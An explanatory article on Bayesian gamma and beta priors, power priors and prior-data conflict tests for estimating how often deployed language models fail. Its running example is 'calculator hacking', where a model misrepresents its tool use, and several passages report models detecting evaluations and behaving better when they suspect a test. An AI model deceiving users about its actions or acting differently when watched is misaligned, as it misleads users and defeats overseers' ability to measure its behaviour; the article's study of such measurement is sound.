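# Imprecise conjugate models for estimating how often deployed AI systems fail

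## Failure rates, incident counts and conjugate priors

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst estimates an unknown quantity by expressing prior beliefs about it as a probability distribution and revising that distribution when data arrive. Most Bayesian analyses start from a single distribution. With an imprecise conjugate model, the analyst starts from a set of distributions, revises each one, and reports the lowest and highest answers. The word "conjugate" refers to families of distributions for which the revision takes only a few additions and a division.

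Imprecise conjugate models are useful to developers of AI systems, who learn about failures in two stages. Before release, they run evaluations to estimate how often the system will fail in use. After release, they see the first incidents, usually only a few, which sometimes suggest a rate many times higher than the estimate. With so few incidents, it is unclear how far to revise the estimate. Working that out requires standard statistics for failure counts, which engineers developed for machinery long before anyone applied them to language models.

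### Failures, exposure and a running example

A failure here is any event of a kind that someone has described in advance and can recognise when it happens. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use "failure" for whatever event is of interest, a crash in one calculation and a death in another. The description matters because a system has a separate failure rate for each kind of failure.

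Exposure is the amount of use during which an observer could have seen failures. It might be measured in miles for a car, hours for a pump, and turns for a chatbot assistant, where a turn is one response from the model. Turns that nobody logs or checks do not count, so if a developer serves a million turns and inspects 20,000, the exposure is 20,000 turns. The failure rate is the expected number of failures of the stated kind per unit of exposure. If exposure, t, is measured in units of 100,000 turns, then 20,000 turns give t = 0.2.

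OpenAI's published data on "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4 can serve as a running example. In this failure, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2 per 100,000 in production traffic.

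Suppose the developer had looked at an early window of 20,000 turns and found 7 incidents. Seven is the whole number closest to what the production rate would give, which is 35.2 × 0.2 = 7.04. If s is the number of failures, the window has s = 7 and t = 0.2, and the observed rate s/t is 35 per 100,000. This rate describes only the window, and the developer can only estimate the failure rate, which is a property of the system in use.

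### Two models for a count

If the true rate were 35.2, how far from 7 could the count have fallen by chance? The usual answer comes from the Poisson distribution. Write λ for the failure rate. The probability of exactly s failures in exposure t is

P(s) = e^(−λt) · (λt)^s / s!

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures in one stretch of use don't affect failures in another. Reliability engineers still start from these assumptions. For example, *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) takes each failure rate as constant, so the waiting time to a failure has an exponential distribution and the number of failures has a Poisson distribution. At 35.2 failures per 100,000 turns, the average wait would be about 2,800 turns.

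For the early window, the formula gives a 14.9% chance of exactly 7 incidents and a 94% chance of 3 to 12. So 7 is a typical result at the production rate, but the same system could easily have produced 4 or 10, which means a count this small gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

The binomial distribution describes a slightly different situation. Here there are n separate uses, each of which either fails or does not, and each fails with the same probability p:

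P(s) = [n! / (s! (n − s)!)] · p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s)

Zhao and colleagues treat every mile a vehicle drives as one use. This approach also suits graded conversations, where a grader labels each turn as calculator hacking or not, and no turn can count twice.

When failures are rare and uses are many, the choice between the binomial and Poisson models hardly matters. With p = 0.000352 and n = 20,000, both give a 14.9% probability of 7 failures, and the two figures differ only in the fifth decimal place. The models differ more when failures are common. With 20 uses and a failure probability of 0.35, the expected count is again 7, but the binomial probability of exactly 7 failures is 18.4%, while the Poisson probability is still 14.9%. The Poisson formula even gives a small probability to more than 20 failures in 20 uses. Because the models nearly agree for rare events, the literature uses "failure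 rate" loosely for either the Poisson parameter λ or the probability p of failure per mile, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper. Here "failure rate" means λ, and p is called a failure probability.

### What a window without failures can establish

Early windows often contain no incidents. The failure rate may still be above zero, and the Poisson model gives an upper limit for it. The chance of no failures in exposure t is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). Any rate above 3/t would therefore produce a window with no incidents less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper confidence limit, and the shortcut the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion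 in the medical literature to 1975 but doesn't settle where it originated. For the binomial model, the limit is 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30.

In the running example, 20,000 turns without an incident would give a limit of 3/0.2 = 15 per 100,000 turns, nearly nine times the forecast of 1.7. This result would be strong evidence against the production rate of 35.2, under which it has a probability of less than 0.1%, but it would do little to confirm the forecast. The developer would need about 176,000 turns without an incident to bring the limit down to 1.7.

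The limit is easy to misread as an estimate. In drug safety, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug is on the market, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that an effect nobody saw in the trials can therefore be assigned a higher frequency than it really has. A system with a true rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns would get through the 20,000-turn window without incident 71% of the time, and the limit would then be 15. The rule also assumes that somebody was looking for failures. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long.

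Zhao and colleagues explain that classical confidence of this kind describes the test. If the rate were above the 95% limit of 15, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. A second misreading is that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below 15. The Bayesian approach can give the rate itself a probability, but the analyst has to say something about which rates were plausible before the test began.

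### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In a Bayesian analysis that starting point is the prior distribution, or prior: a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate, which the analyst fixes before seeing the new data. The data come in through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed count, read as a function of the rate. For 7 incidents in 20,000 turns, the likelihood is 0.149 at a rate of 35.2, 0.0034 at a rate of 10, and about 0.00000007 at the forecast rate of 1.7. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication:

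posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the total probability one. The result is the posterior distribution, which represents the analyst's state of knowledge after seeing the data and can serve as the prior for the next set of data.

Computing that constant generally requires an integral with no closed-form solution. A conjugate prior avoids this problem because its posterior stays in the same family of distributions, so updating only changes the parameters. Walter (2015), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference with Sets of Conjugate Priors*, describes this as trading flexibility for tractability, and adds that practical Bayesian work mostly kept to conjugate priors until simulation methods made other choices feasible. Conjugate priors are now attractive because they make it easy to see what the prior and the data each contribute to the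 answer, not because they save computation.

### The gamma prior for a rate

The conjugate prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. Textbooks describe it by a shape parameter and a rate parameter (the second has an unlucky name, since it is not the failure rate). It becomes easier to interpret when the analyst writes it with two other numbers. The prior guess y0 is the mean of the prior, and the prior strength n0 is the amount of exposure that the prior counts as being worth. The shape is then n0·y0 and the rate parameter is n0:

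prior ∝ λ^(n0·y0 − 1) · e^(−n0·λ)

As a function of λ, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^s · e^(−λt). Multiplying the two means adding the exponents:

posterior ∝ λ^(n0·y0 + s − 1) · e^(−(n0 + t)·λ)

This is again a gamma distribution. Its strength is n0 + t, and its mean is

(n0·y0 + s) / (n0 + t)

The prior acts like an imaginary earlier window with exposure n0 and n0·y0 failures, which the analyst pools with the real window. Equivalently, the posterior mean is an average of the prior guess y0 and the observed rate s/t, with weights proportional to n0 and t.

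In the running example, the forecast gives y0 = 1.7 but no value for n0, so the table uses three values of n0. The weight in the third column is n0/(n0 + t).

| Prior strength n0 | The same in turns | Weight on the forecast | Posterior mean per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 33% | 23.90 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 83% | 7.25 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 98% | 2.35 |

Every row uses the same forecast and the same 7 incidents, but the answers differ by a factor of ten. If the window had contained no incidents, the choice of n0 would have affected the posterior mean much less. The mean would have fallen from 1.7 to 1.42 with n0 = 1 and barely changed with n0 = 10. Prior strength also affects the prior's variance, which is y0/n0. An analyst who sets n0 = 10 is in effect saying that the rate is 1.7 give or take 0.4, while n0 = 1 would mean give or take 1.3.

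### The beta prior for a probability

For the binomial model the conjugate prior is the beta distribution, which lives on the numbers between 0 and 1. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, write it in the same two parameters:

prior ∝ p^(n0·y0 − 1) · (1 − p)^(n0·(1 − y0) − 1)

Now y0 is the expected probability of failure per use, and n0 counts uses. The term "success" refers to whichever outcome the analyst is counting, here a failure. After s failures in n uses, the posterior strength is n0 + n and the posterior mean is (n0·y0 + s)/(n0 + n), which is also the probability that the next use will fail. With n0 = 100,000 turns and y0 = 0.000017, the early window gives a posterior mean of 8.7/120,000, or 7.25 failures per 100,000 turns, exactly the same as the gamma prior with n0 = 1 gave.

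Walter shows that one construction yields conjugate priors for a large class of models, including the Poisson, binomial and normal, and that all of these priors update by the same weighted average. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) uses this form of the beta prior because it makes the averaging between prior and data visible.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a very weak beta prior to keep categories with no recorded incidents from getting an estimated rate of exactly zero. They add half a failure to every count and one turn to every total, which amounts to a prior strength of one turn and a prior guess of one half. That guess would be absurd as a belief, since it would mean that every second turn fails. At a strength of one turn, though, it changes the early window's estimate only from 35 to 37.5 per 100,000. The prior matters more when there are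 no failures. In a failure-free window of 20,000 turns, it would produce an estimate of 2.5 per 100,000, which is above the forecast of 1.7.

### Exchangeability

All these updates depend on the data only through the totals, so it makes no difference when in the window the incidents occurred or whether the developer updates once or several times. For example, suppose the developer uses the gamma prior with n0 = 1 and splits the window in two. Three incidents in the first 10,000 turns raise the posterior mean to 4.27, and four in the second 10,000 raise it to 7.25, the same as after a single update.

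An analyst who accepts this judges that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. Statisticians call this judgement exchangeability. If each turn either fails or does not, exchangeability means that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of failures are equally probable.

Exchangeable turns need not be independent. An analyst might give even odds to failure rates of 1.7 and 35.2 per 100,000 turns and rule out all others. The next turn then has an 18.45 in 100,000 chance of failing. If it fails, the higher rate becomes far more credible, and the chance for the turn after that rises to about 33.7 in 100,000. Each turn gives information about the others because they share one unknown rate, but their order still does not matter.

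The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every case has this structure, provided the sequence of observations is unlimited. If such a sequence of yes-or-no observations is exchangeable, there is a distribution F for which

P(a given sequence with s failures in n turns) = ∫ p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s) dF(p)

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence when turns are independent and each fails with probability p. The integral averages this over the possible values of p. An analyst who judges the turns exchangeable can therefore treat them as independent draws with one unknown failure probability, whose prior is F. De Finetti's theorem does not specify the shape of F, and analysts choose a beta distribution mostly for convenience.

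The condition that the sequence be unlimited is necessary. If an urn holds one red ball and one white ball and both are drawn, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But a red ball first guarantees a white ball second, which no average over independent draws can reproduce. For 20,000 turns out of many millions, the discrepancy is too small to matter. Exchangeability is the more demanding assumption, and an analyst would have to drop it if, for example, the developer replaced the model with a new version halfway through the window.

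## Pre-deployment evaluations as a source of the prior

The gamma prior needs two numbers, a prior guess y0 and a prior strength n0, and before release developers have little besides evaluations to base them on. Most evaluations are poorly suited to this, because developers write them to find out whether they can make a model fail, or whether a new model handles difficult cases better than the old one. Developers can estimate a failure rate from an evaluation only if its prompts resemble ordinary use and the model responds to them as it would in deployment.

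### What ordinary evaluations leave out

OpenAI tests its models on a set of "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average production traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, but Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment failures per 100,000 turns in production, or 0.06%.

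A test failure rate can't be converted to a production rate by dividing by a constant, because the ratio between the two varies. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they fitted a line between the logarithms of the test result and the production rate for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

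Models can also often tell a test from real use. In the same study, GPT-5.2 read its own transcripts and labelled each one as real traffic or an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test suite as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from production, citing giveaways such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 reasoned about graders or monitors in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of production samples. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI calls this habit metagaming and reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast failure rate will be too low, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't correct it.

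Even a realistic test can be too small to catch rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the rate is about 3 per 100,000, which is the same calculation as the rule of three. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For failures this rare, difficult prompts are still the better tool. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could oversample the contexts where failures are likely and then correct the estimate accordingly.

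### Replaying old conversations

That method, deployment simulation, starts from recent conversations between users and the model already in service, with identifying information removed. The researchers pick user messages at random and keep only the conversation up to and including each chosen message (the prefix). The candidate model then writes the next response. Automated graders check that response for each kind of failure, and the share of responses that fail is the forecast. After release, the same graders, with the same instructions, check the new model's production traffic.

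Each prefix yields only one new turn, so the simulation misses anything that develops as users and the new model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study covers 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of deception, including fabricated facts, lies about tools and calculator hacking. The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The data exclude enterprise accounts, traffic from outside developers' applications, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The production rate of 35.2 in the running example therefore covers only this filtered traffic, as graded by GPT-5, over two weeks starting a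 week after release.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with production rates for 20 categories across three releases. Over the resulting 60 pairs, the two correlated at 0.91 on the log scale. Most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the production rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

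The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Any forecast that gets this general ordering right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's production rates.

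Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. In 13 cases, the production rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast the size of the rates better than the previous model's rate did, but they found no support for it. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed count, averaged over categories. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It helped with failures whose rate changed, coming closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

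A developer cannot know before release which failure rates will change, so the old rate is a serious alternative to the simulation as a source of y0. For calculator hacking, the old rate was 11.0 per 100,000, which was too low by a factor of about 3, while the simulation's estimate was too low by a factor of 21.

The average score also depends heavily on a few common failures. Fabricated facts counted most against the simulation and lying about tools counted most in its favour, by nearly equal amounts, so the simulation came closer to matching the old rate than to clearly losing to it.

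### Changes after registration

Williams and colleagues document two changes they made to the analysis after first registering it. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, weeks after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production outcomes, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic pipeline. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One was in the calculation of the challenging-prompts estimates, and fixing it made that rival method stronger. The other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error had made GPT-5.2's rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

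The Williams and colleagues paper gives the results at each stage:

| Stage | Simulation beats the old rate | p | Simulation beats challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers say it does not count as confirmation because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes.

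The running example's forecast of 1.7, dated 20 April, is blind but not strictly pre-release. The choice of pipeline can matter. For harassment, the system card that OpenAI published at release implies a rate of 46.6 per 100,000, the revised forecast was 36.5, and the production rate was 63.4.

### Why the calculator-hacking forecast missed

There are two obvious ways for a replay to go wrong. People may have brought different requests to GPT-5.4 than they had brought to GPT-5.2, which is prefix shift. Or the simulation may have run the model differently from the way the live product does, which is environment mismatch. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own production traffic. These prefixes are the right ones by construction, so any gap that remains between this simulation and production comes from the environment.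 The gap between the two simulations, which share an environment, comes from the prefixes. The two errors multiply:

production / forecast = (production / replay on own prefixes) × (replay on own prefixes / forecast)

The two factors partly cancel when one is above 1 and the other is below it. But environment mismatch contributed most to the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 35.2/1.7 = 20.7, so environment mismatch accounts for a factor of at least 8. This implies that GPT-5.4 hacked the calculator at most about 4 times per 100,000 turns when it answered its own users' prompts in the simulator, compared with 35 times in production.

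The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the production one, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to deal with, because live search results or a user's files may have changed by the time of the replay. In later experiments with coding tasks, the researchers used a second language model to simulate the tools. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, the judge wrongly picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these sources and the 50% expected from guessing.

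Evaluation awareness would also show up as environment mismatch, because the model would be reacting to something in the simulator that is absent from production. The study found little sign of this in ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones, and the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate on all three of the study's measures of awareness.

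Newer results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed awareness only 2.8% of the time on the same replayed tasks. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about oversight was almost equally common in the replay and in production. In more conventional tests of Astra, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

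### From simulated turns to a prior strength

Errors of this kind don't shrink as the simulation gets larger. A developer who simulates ten times as many turns in the same faulty environment will get a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. This limits how strong the prior should be.

Suppose the simulation produced s0 failures in exposure t0. If simulated turns were as good as deployed turns, the developer could treat them as an earlier window and update in the ordinary way. To count them for less, statisticians use the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 and which has become a standard way of bringing data from old clinical trials into the analysis of new ones. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a0 between 0 and 1, the discount:

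prior ∝ (likelihood of the simulated data)^a0 × initial prior

With a0 = 0, as *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, only the initial prior remains, and a0 = 1 gives the ordinary update. A low value of a0 is therefore a heavy discount. Raising the Poisson likelihood to the power a0 multiplies both of its exponents, s0 and −λ·t0, by a0. If the initial prior is proportional to 1/λ, which adds no failures and no exposure of its own, the result is a gamma prior with

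y0 = s0/t0 and n0 = a0·t0

The discount reduces the prior strength without changing the prior guess. This matches the general rule in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) that a power prior is worth about a0 times the number of old observations.

The running example assumes that Williams and colleagues simulated 200,000 turns. They do not state the number outright, but this is a reasonable guess because they list about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2, the source of the prefixes, and OpenAI says the method can't measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With a sample of that size, t0 = 2, and the forecast of 1.7 is based on only three or four simulated incidents.

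| Discount a0 | Simulated turns counted | Prior strength n0 | Standard deviation of a prior with mean 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2 | 0.9 |

If the true sample was half as large, every n0 in the table halves too.

Choosing the right row is harder. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that giving a0 its own prior and estimating it from the data works poorly for a broad class of regression models. As data accumulate, the estimate of a0 goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but it doesn't go to one when they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also reports the second result. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* derives a discount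 that does reach one for fully compatible data, but it depends on how far the old and new data disagree. The developer can't measure that before release, because there are no deployed turns from the new model yet.

The analyst can use the track record of earlier simulations to choose n0. A gamma prior has a standard deviation of 1/√(n0·y0) times its mean, and n0 can be set so that this matches the spread of past errors. Across the 19 GPT-5.4 categories other than calculator hacking, the ratio of production rate to forecast has a standard deviation equal to 57% of its mean. A prior with mean 1.7 has the same relative spread when n0 is about 1.8, which is hardly any discount. Including calculator hacking raises the spread to 180% of the mean and lowers the matching n0 to about 0.2.

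This calculation uses hindsight, since nobody had the GPT-5.4 outcomes before release, but it shows that one badly wrong forecast among 20 can change the appropriate strength by a factor of ten. A developer therefore has good reason to use a range of values instead of one. The running example uses discounts from 0.05 to 1, or n0 from 0.1 to 2.

### A range for the prior guess

Discounting the forecast gives it less weight but doesn't change y0, which will be too low if the simulator tends to produce too few failures. The errors so far lean that way. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one matched the production rate. The high forecasts were off by a factor of at most 1.5, while the low ones, excluding calculator hacking, were off by factors of up to 3.5.

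The running example therefore lets y0 range from 1 to 5, which allows for a production rate between about 0.6 and 2.9 times the forecast of 1.7. Seventeen of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories fell within those limits, as did 16 of the 18 forecasts of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A developer could in principle have worked out those 18 before GPT-5.4 came out, so the range does not depend on hindsight.

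Some analysts would want a wider range, because the previous model's rate of 11.0 lies outside this one and production rates drift from week to week within a single release. There was also a specific reason to expect larger errors for calculator hacking, which involves a tool. Sheahan and Carroll replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and found errors about 37 times larger for six failures connected with tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, than for the other failures.

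Evaluators outside the company would need a wider range for every kind of failure because they have no access to production traffic. The WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time, so the range around a forecast of 1.7 would be 0.15 to 19.

A developer who trusts the simulation to be about as accurate as it usually is would use a range of 1 to 5 for y0. For every prior with y0 in that range, whatever its strength, the expected number of incidents in the first 20,000 turns is at most one.

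## Prior-data conflict: how a conjugate model hides it and how tests detect it

In the running example, seven incidents occurred in a window where the developer had expected at most one. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning that the data are very surprising under the prior but too few to outweigh it. A conjugate model applies the same weighted average to surprising and unsurprising data, so its posterior doesn't reveal the conflict. Separate tests can detect it well with seven incidents, but much less well with two or three.

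Suppose the developer fully trusts the simulation and counts each simulated turn as a real one, so y0 = 1.7 and n0 = 2.

### Bad forecast, wrong model or bad luck

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish prior-data conflict from a failure of the sampling model. The sampling model, here the Poisson, gives the probability of the data for each value of the parameter. It fails when the data are surprising at every value. In a prior-data conflict, the data are unsurprising at some values, but the prior gives those values almost no probability. Seven incidents are a typical count at a rate of 35.2, so they are no evidence against the Poisson model.

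No single total can be evidence against the Poisson model, because a failure rate of s/t always makes the total unremarkable. To check the model, the developer needs more detail, such as when the incidents occurred. Suppose the developer divides the window into ten blocks of 2,000 turns each. Under the Poisson model, each incident is equally likely to fall in any block, whatever the failure rate, so the chance that all seven fall in the same block is one in a million. If they did, the developer should look for a shared cause, perhaps one user repeating a request or a search tool that was down for an hour. The developer should do this check before checking the prior, because, as *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out, no prior can produce sound inferences from a poor model.

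The forecast could also be right and the window unlucky. At a true rate of 1.7, 4.6% of windows this size would contain two or more incidents, so bad luck could reasonably explain two. Only about one window in 13 million would contain seven or more. Further data help distinguish bad luck from a wrong forecast, because incidents should fall back to the forecast rate in the next window if the first was unlucky, but would continue at the higher rate if the forecast was wrong.

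### How the update averages the conflict away

With 20,000 turns of real use, the forecast still gets 91% of the weight. The posterior mean is (3.4 + 7)/2.2, or 4.7 per 100,000 turns, and the central 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 8.0. The posterior probability that the rate is at least as high as the production rate of 35.2 is less than 10^(−21).

A quite different history would have led to the same posterior. Suppose the simulation had forecast 4.7 incidents per 100,000 turns, with the same strength, and the window had then contained one incident, close to the 0.94 expected. The posterior depends only on n0 + t, which is still 2.2, and on n0·y0 + s, which is still 10.4 (9.4 + 1). A developer whose forecast was accurate would therefore report the same estimate and interval as one whose forecast missed by a factor of 20.

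Critics of conjugate models often describe this as false certainty, but for the gamma prior that needs some care. The standard deviation rises here, from 0.92 to 1.47, so in absolute terms the developer is less certain than before. What falls is the relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which goes from 0.54 to 0.31. For a gamma distribution the relative spread after the update is

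1/√(n0·y0 + s)

so it falls with every incident, however surprising the incident is. That makes sense if the prior is sound, because more incidents do allow a more precise estimate of a rate. It is misleading when the incidents are themselves the evidence that the prior is wrong.

The effect is even plainer in an example about the lifetimes of machine components, which Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict*, use to introduce the problem. They model lifetimes with a Weibull distribution whose shape parameter is 2, which means that the risk of failure grows with age. The unknown quantity is a scale parameter, and its conjugate prior is the inverse gamma distribution. An expert expects a mean lifetime of 9 weeks, which corresponds to a scale of 103.13, and the prior counts as much as two observed lifetimes. Two components then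 fail after 1 week and 2 weeks. With a shape of 2, the update uses squared lifetimes:

(2 × 103.13 + 1² + 2²)/4 = 52.82

This corresponds to a mean lifetime of 6.44 weeks. The two failures alone would give about 1.4 weeks. Walter and Coolen also consider an expert who expects 7 weeks and sees failures at 6 and 7 weeks. The same formula gives 52.45, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of 6.42 weeks, so this expert has almost the same posterior as the one whose components failed within two weeks.

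In the lifetime model, the values of the observed lifetimes don't affect the relative spread of the scale parameter. It is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the prior strength plus the number of lifetimes observed, so two observations reduce it from 1 to 0.58 whether the components last a day or a year. The variance of an inverse gamma distribution with mean y and strength n is y²/(n − 1), which gives standard deviations of 103.1 before the update and 30.5 after it. The preprint gives 145.85 and 60.99 because it uses a mistaken variance formula. The correction strengthens the argument, since the standard deviation falls by 70% instead of 58%. Walter and Coolen add that the problem affects canonical conjugate priors in general, because they all update by the same weighted average.

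### Comparing the count with what the prior predicted

The obvious way to find a conflict is to ask how probable the data were before they arrived. The prior predictive distribution answers this by averaging the Poisson probabilities over all the failure rates that the prior allows. With a gamma prior, the result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(s) = [Γ(n0·y0 + s) / (Γ(n0·y0) · s!)] · [n0/(n0 + t)]^(n0·y0) · [t/(n0 + t)]^s

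Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For the early window, the formula gives a 72% chance of no incidents, 22% of one and 4.5% of two. The chance of seven or more is about one in 400,000.

The statistician George Box proposed a test of this kind in 1980. Its p-value is the total prior predictive probability of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. In the running example, higher counts are always less probable than lower ones, so the p-value is the chance of at least as many incidents as the developer saw.

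| Incidents in 20,000 turns | Observed rate per 100,000 | Posterior mean | Relative spread | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.9 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.4 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 35 | 4.7 | 0.31 | 0.0000025 |

The posterior mean and the relative spread change smoothly down the table, and only the p-value shows that anything is wrong.

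Seven incidents conflict with every prior the developer might reasonably have chosen. If n0 is 0.1 instead of 2, the p-value is 0.0045. If y0 is also 5, the top of its range, the p-value is only 0.02.

Software for these checks exists, but its default settings can mislead when counts are small. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents a package for clinical trials that treats both the prior and the data as normally distributed unless the user asks for an exact calculation. If the standard error of the observed rate is √s/t, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.012 for seven incidents and 0.13 for three. The exact negative binomial values are 0.0000025 and 0.009, so the approximation would miss the conflict at three incidents. It understates the conflict because this standard error grows with the count, so it treats a surprisingly high count as imprecise. For a gamma prior and a count, the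 package's exact option avoids this problem by using the negative binomial distribution.

### Choosing what to compare

Box applied his test to the complete data set. Evans and Moshonov apply it only to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameter. For incidents in a fixed window, this is the total count. They prove that, given this summary, the probability of the remaining detail does not depend on the prior, so the detail provides no evidence about a conflict. Analysts can still use the detail to check the sampling model, as with the ten blocks of turns.

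The restriction can decide whether the test works. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (2011), by Evans and Jang, considers a large sample from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. As the sample grows, Box's p-value for the complete data behaves increasingly like a random number between 0 and 1, even if the prior is badly wrong, because the scatter of the individual observations outweighs everything else. The p-value for the sample mean is more useful because it converges to the prior probability of means that are no more plausible, under the prior, than the true mean.

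Evans and Moshonov also give an example with a yes-or-no outcome. Their beta prior has a mean of 0.2 and puts most of its probability below one half. They simulate ten trials with a success probability of 0.9 and get nine successes and a p-value of 0.0001. Ten trials with a success probability of 0.25 produce one success and a p-value of 0.74.

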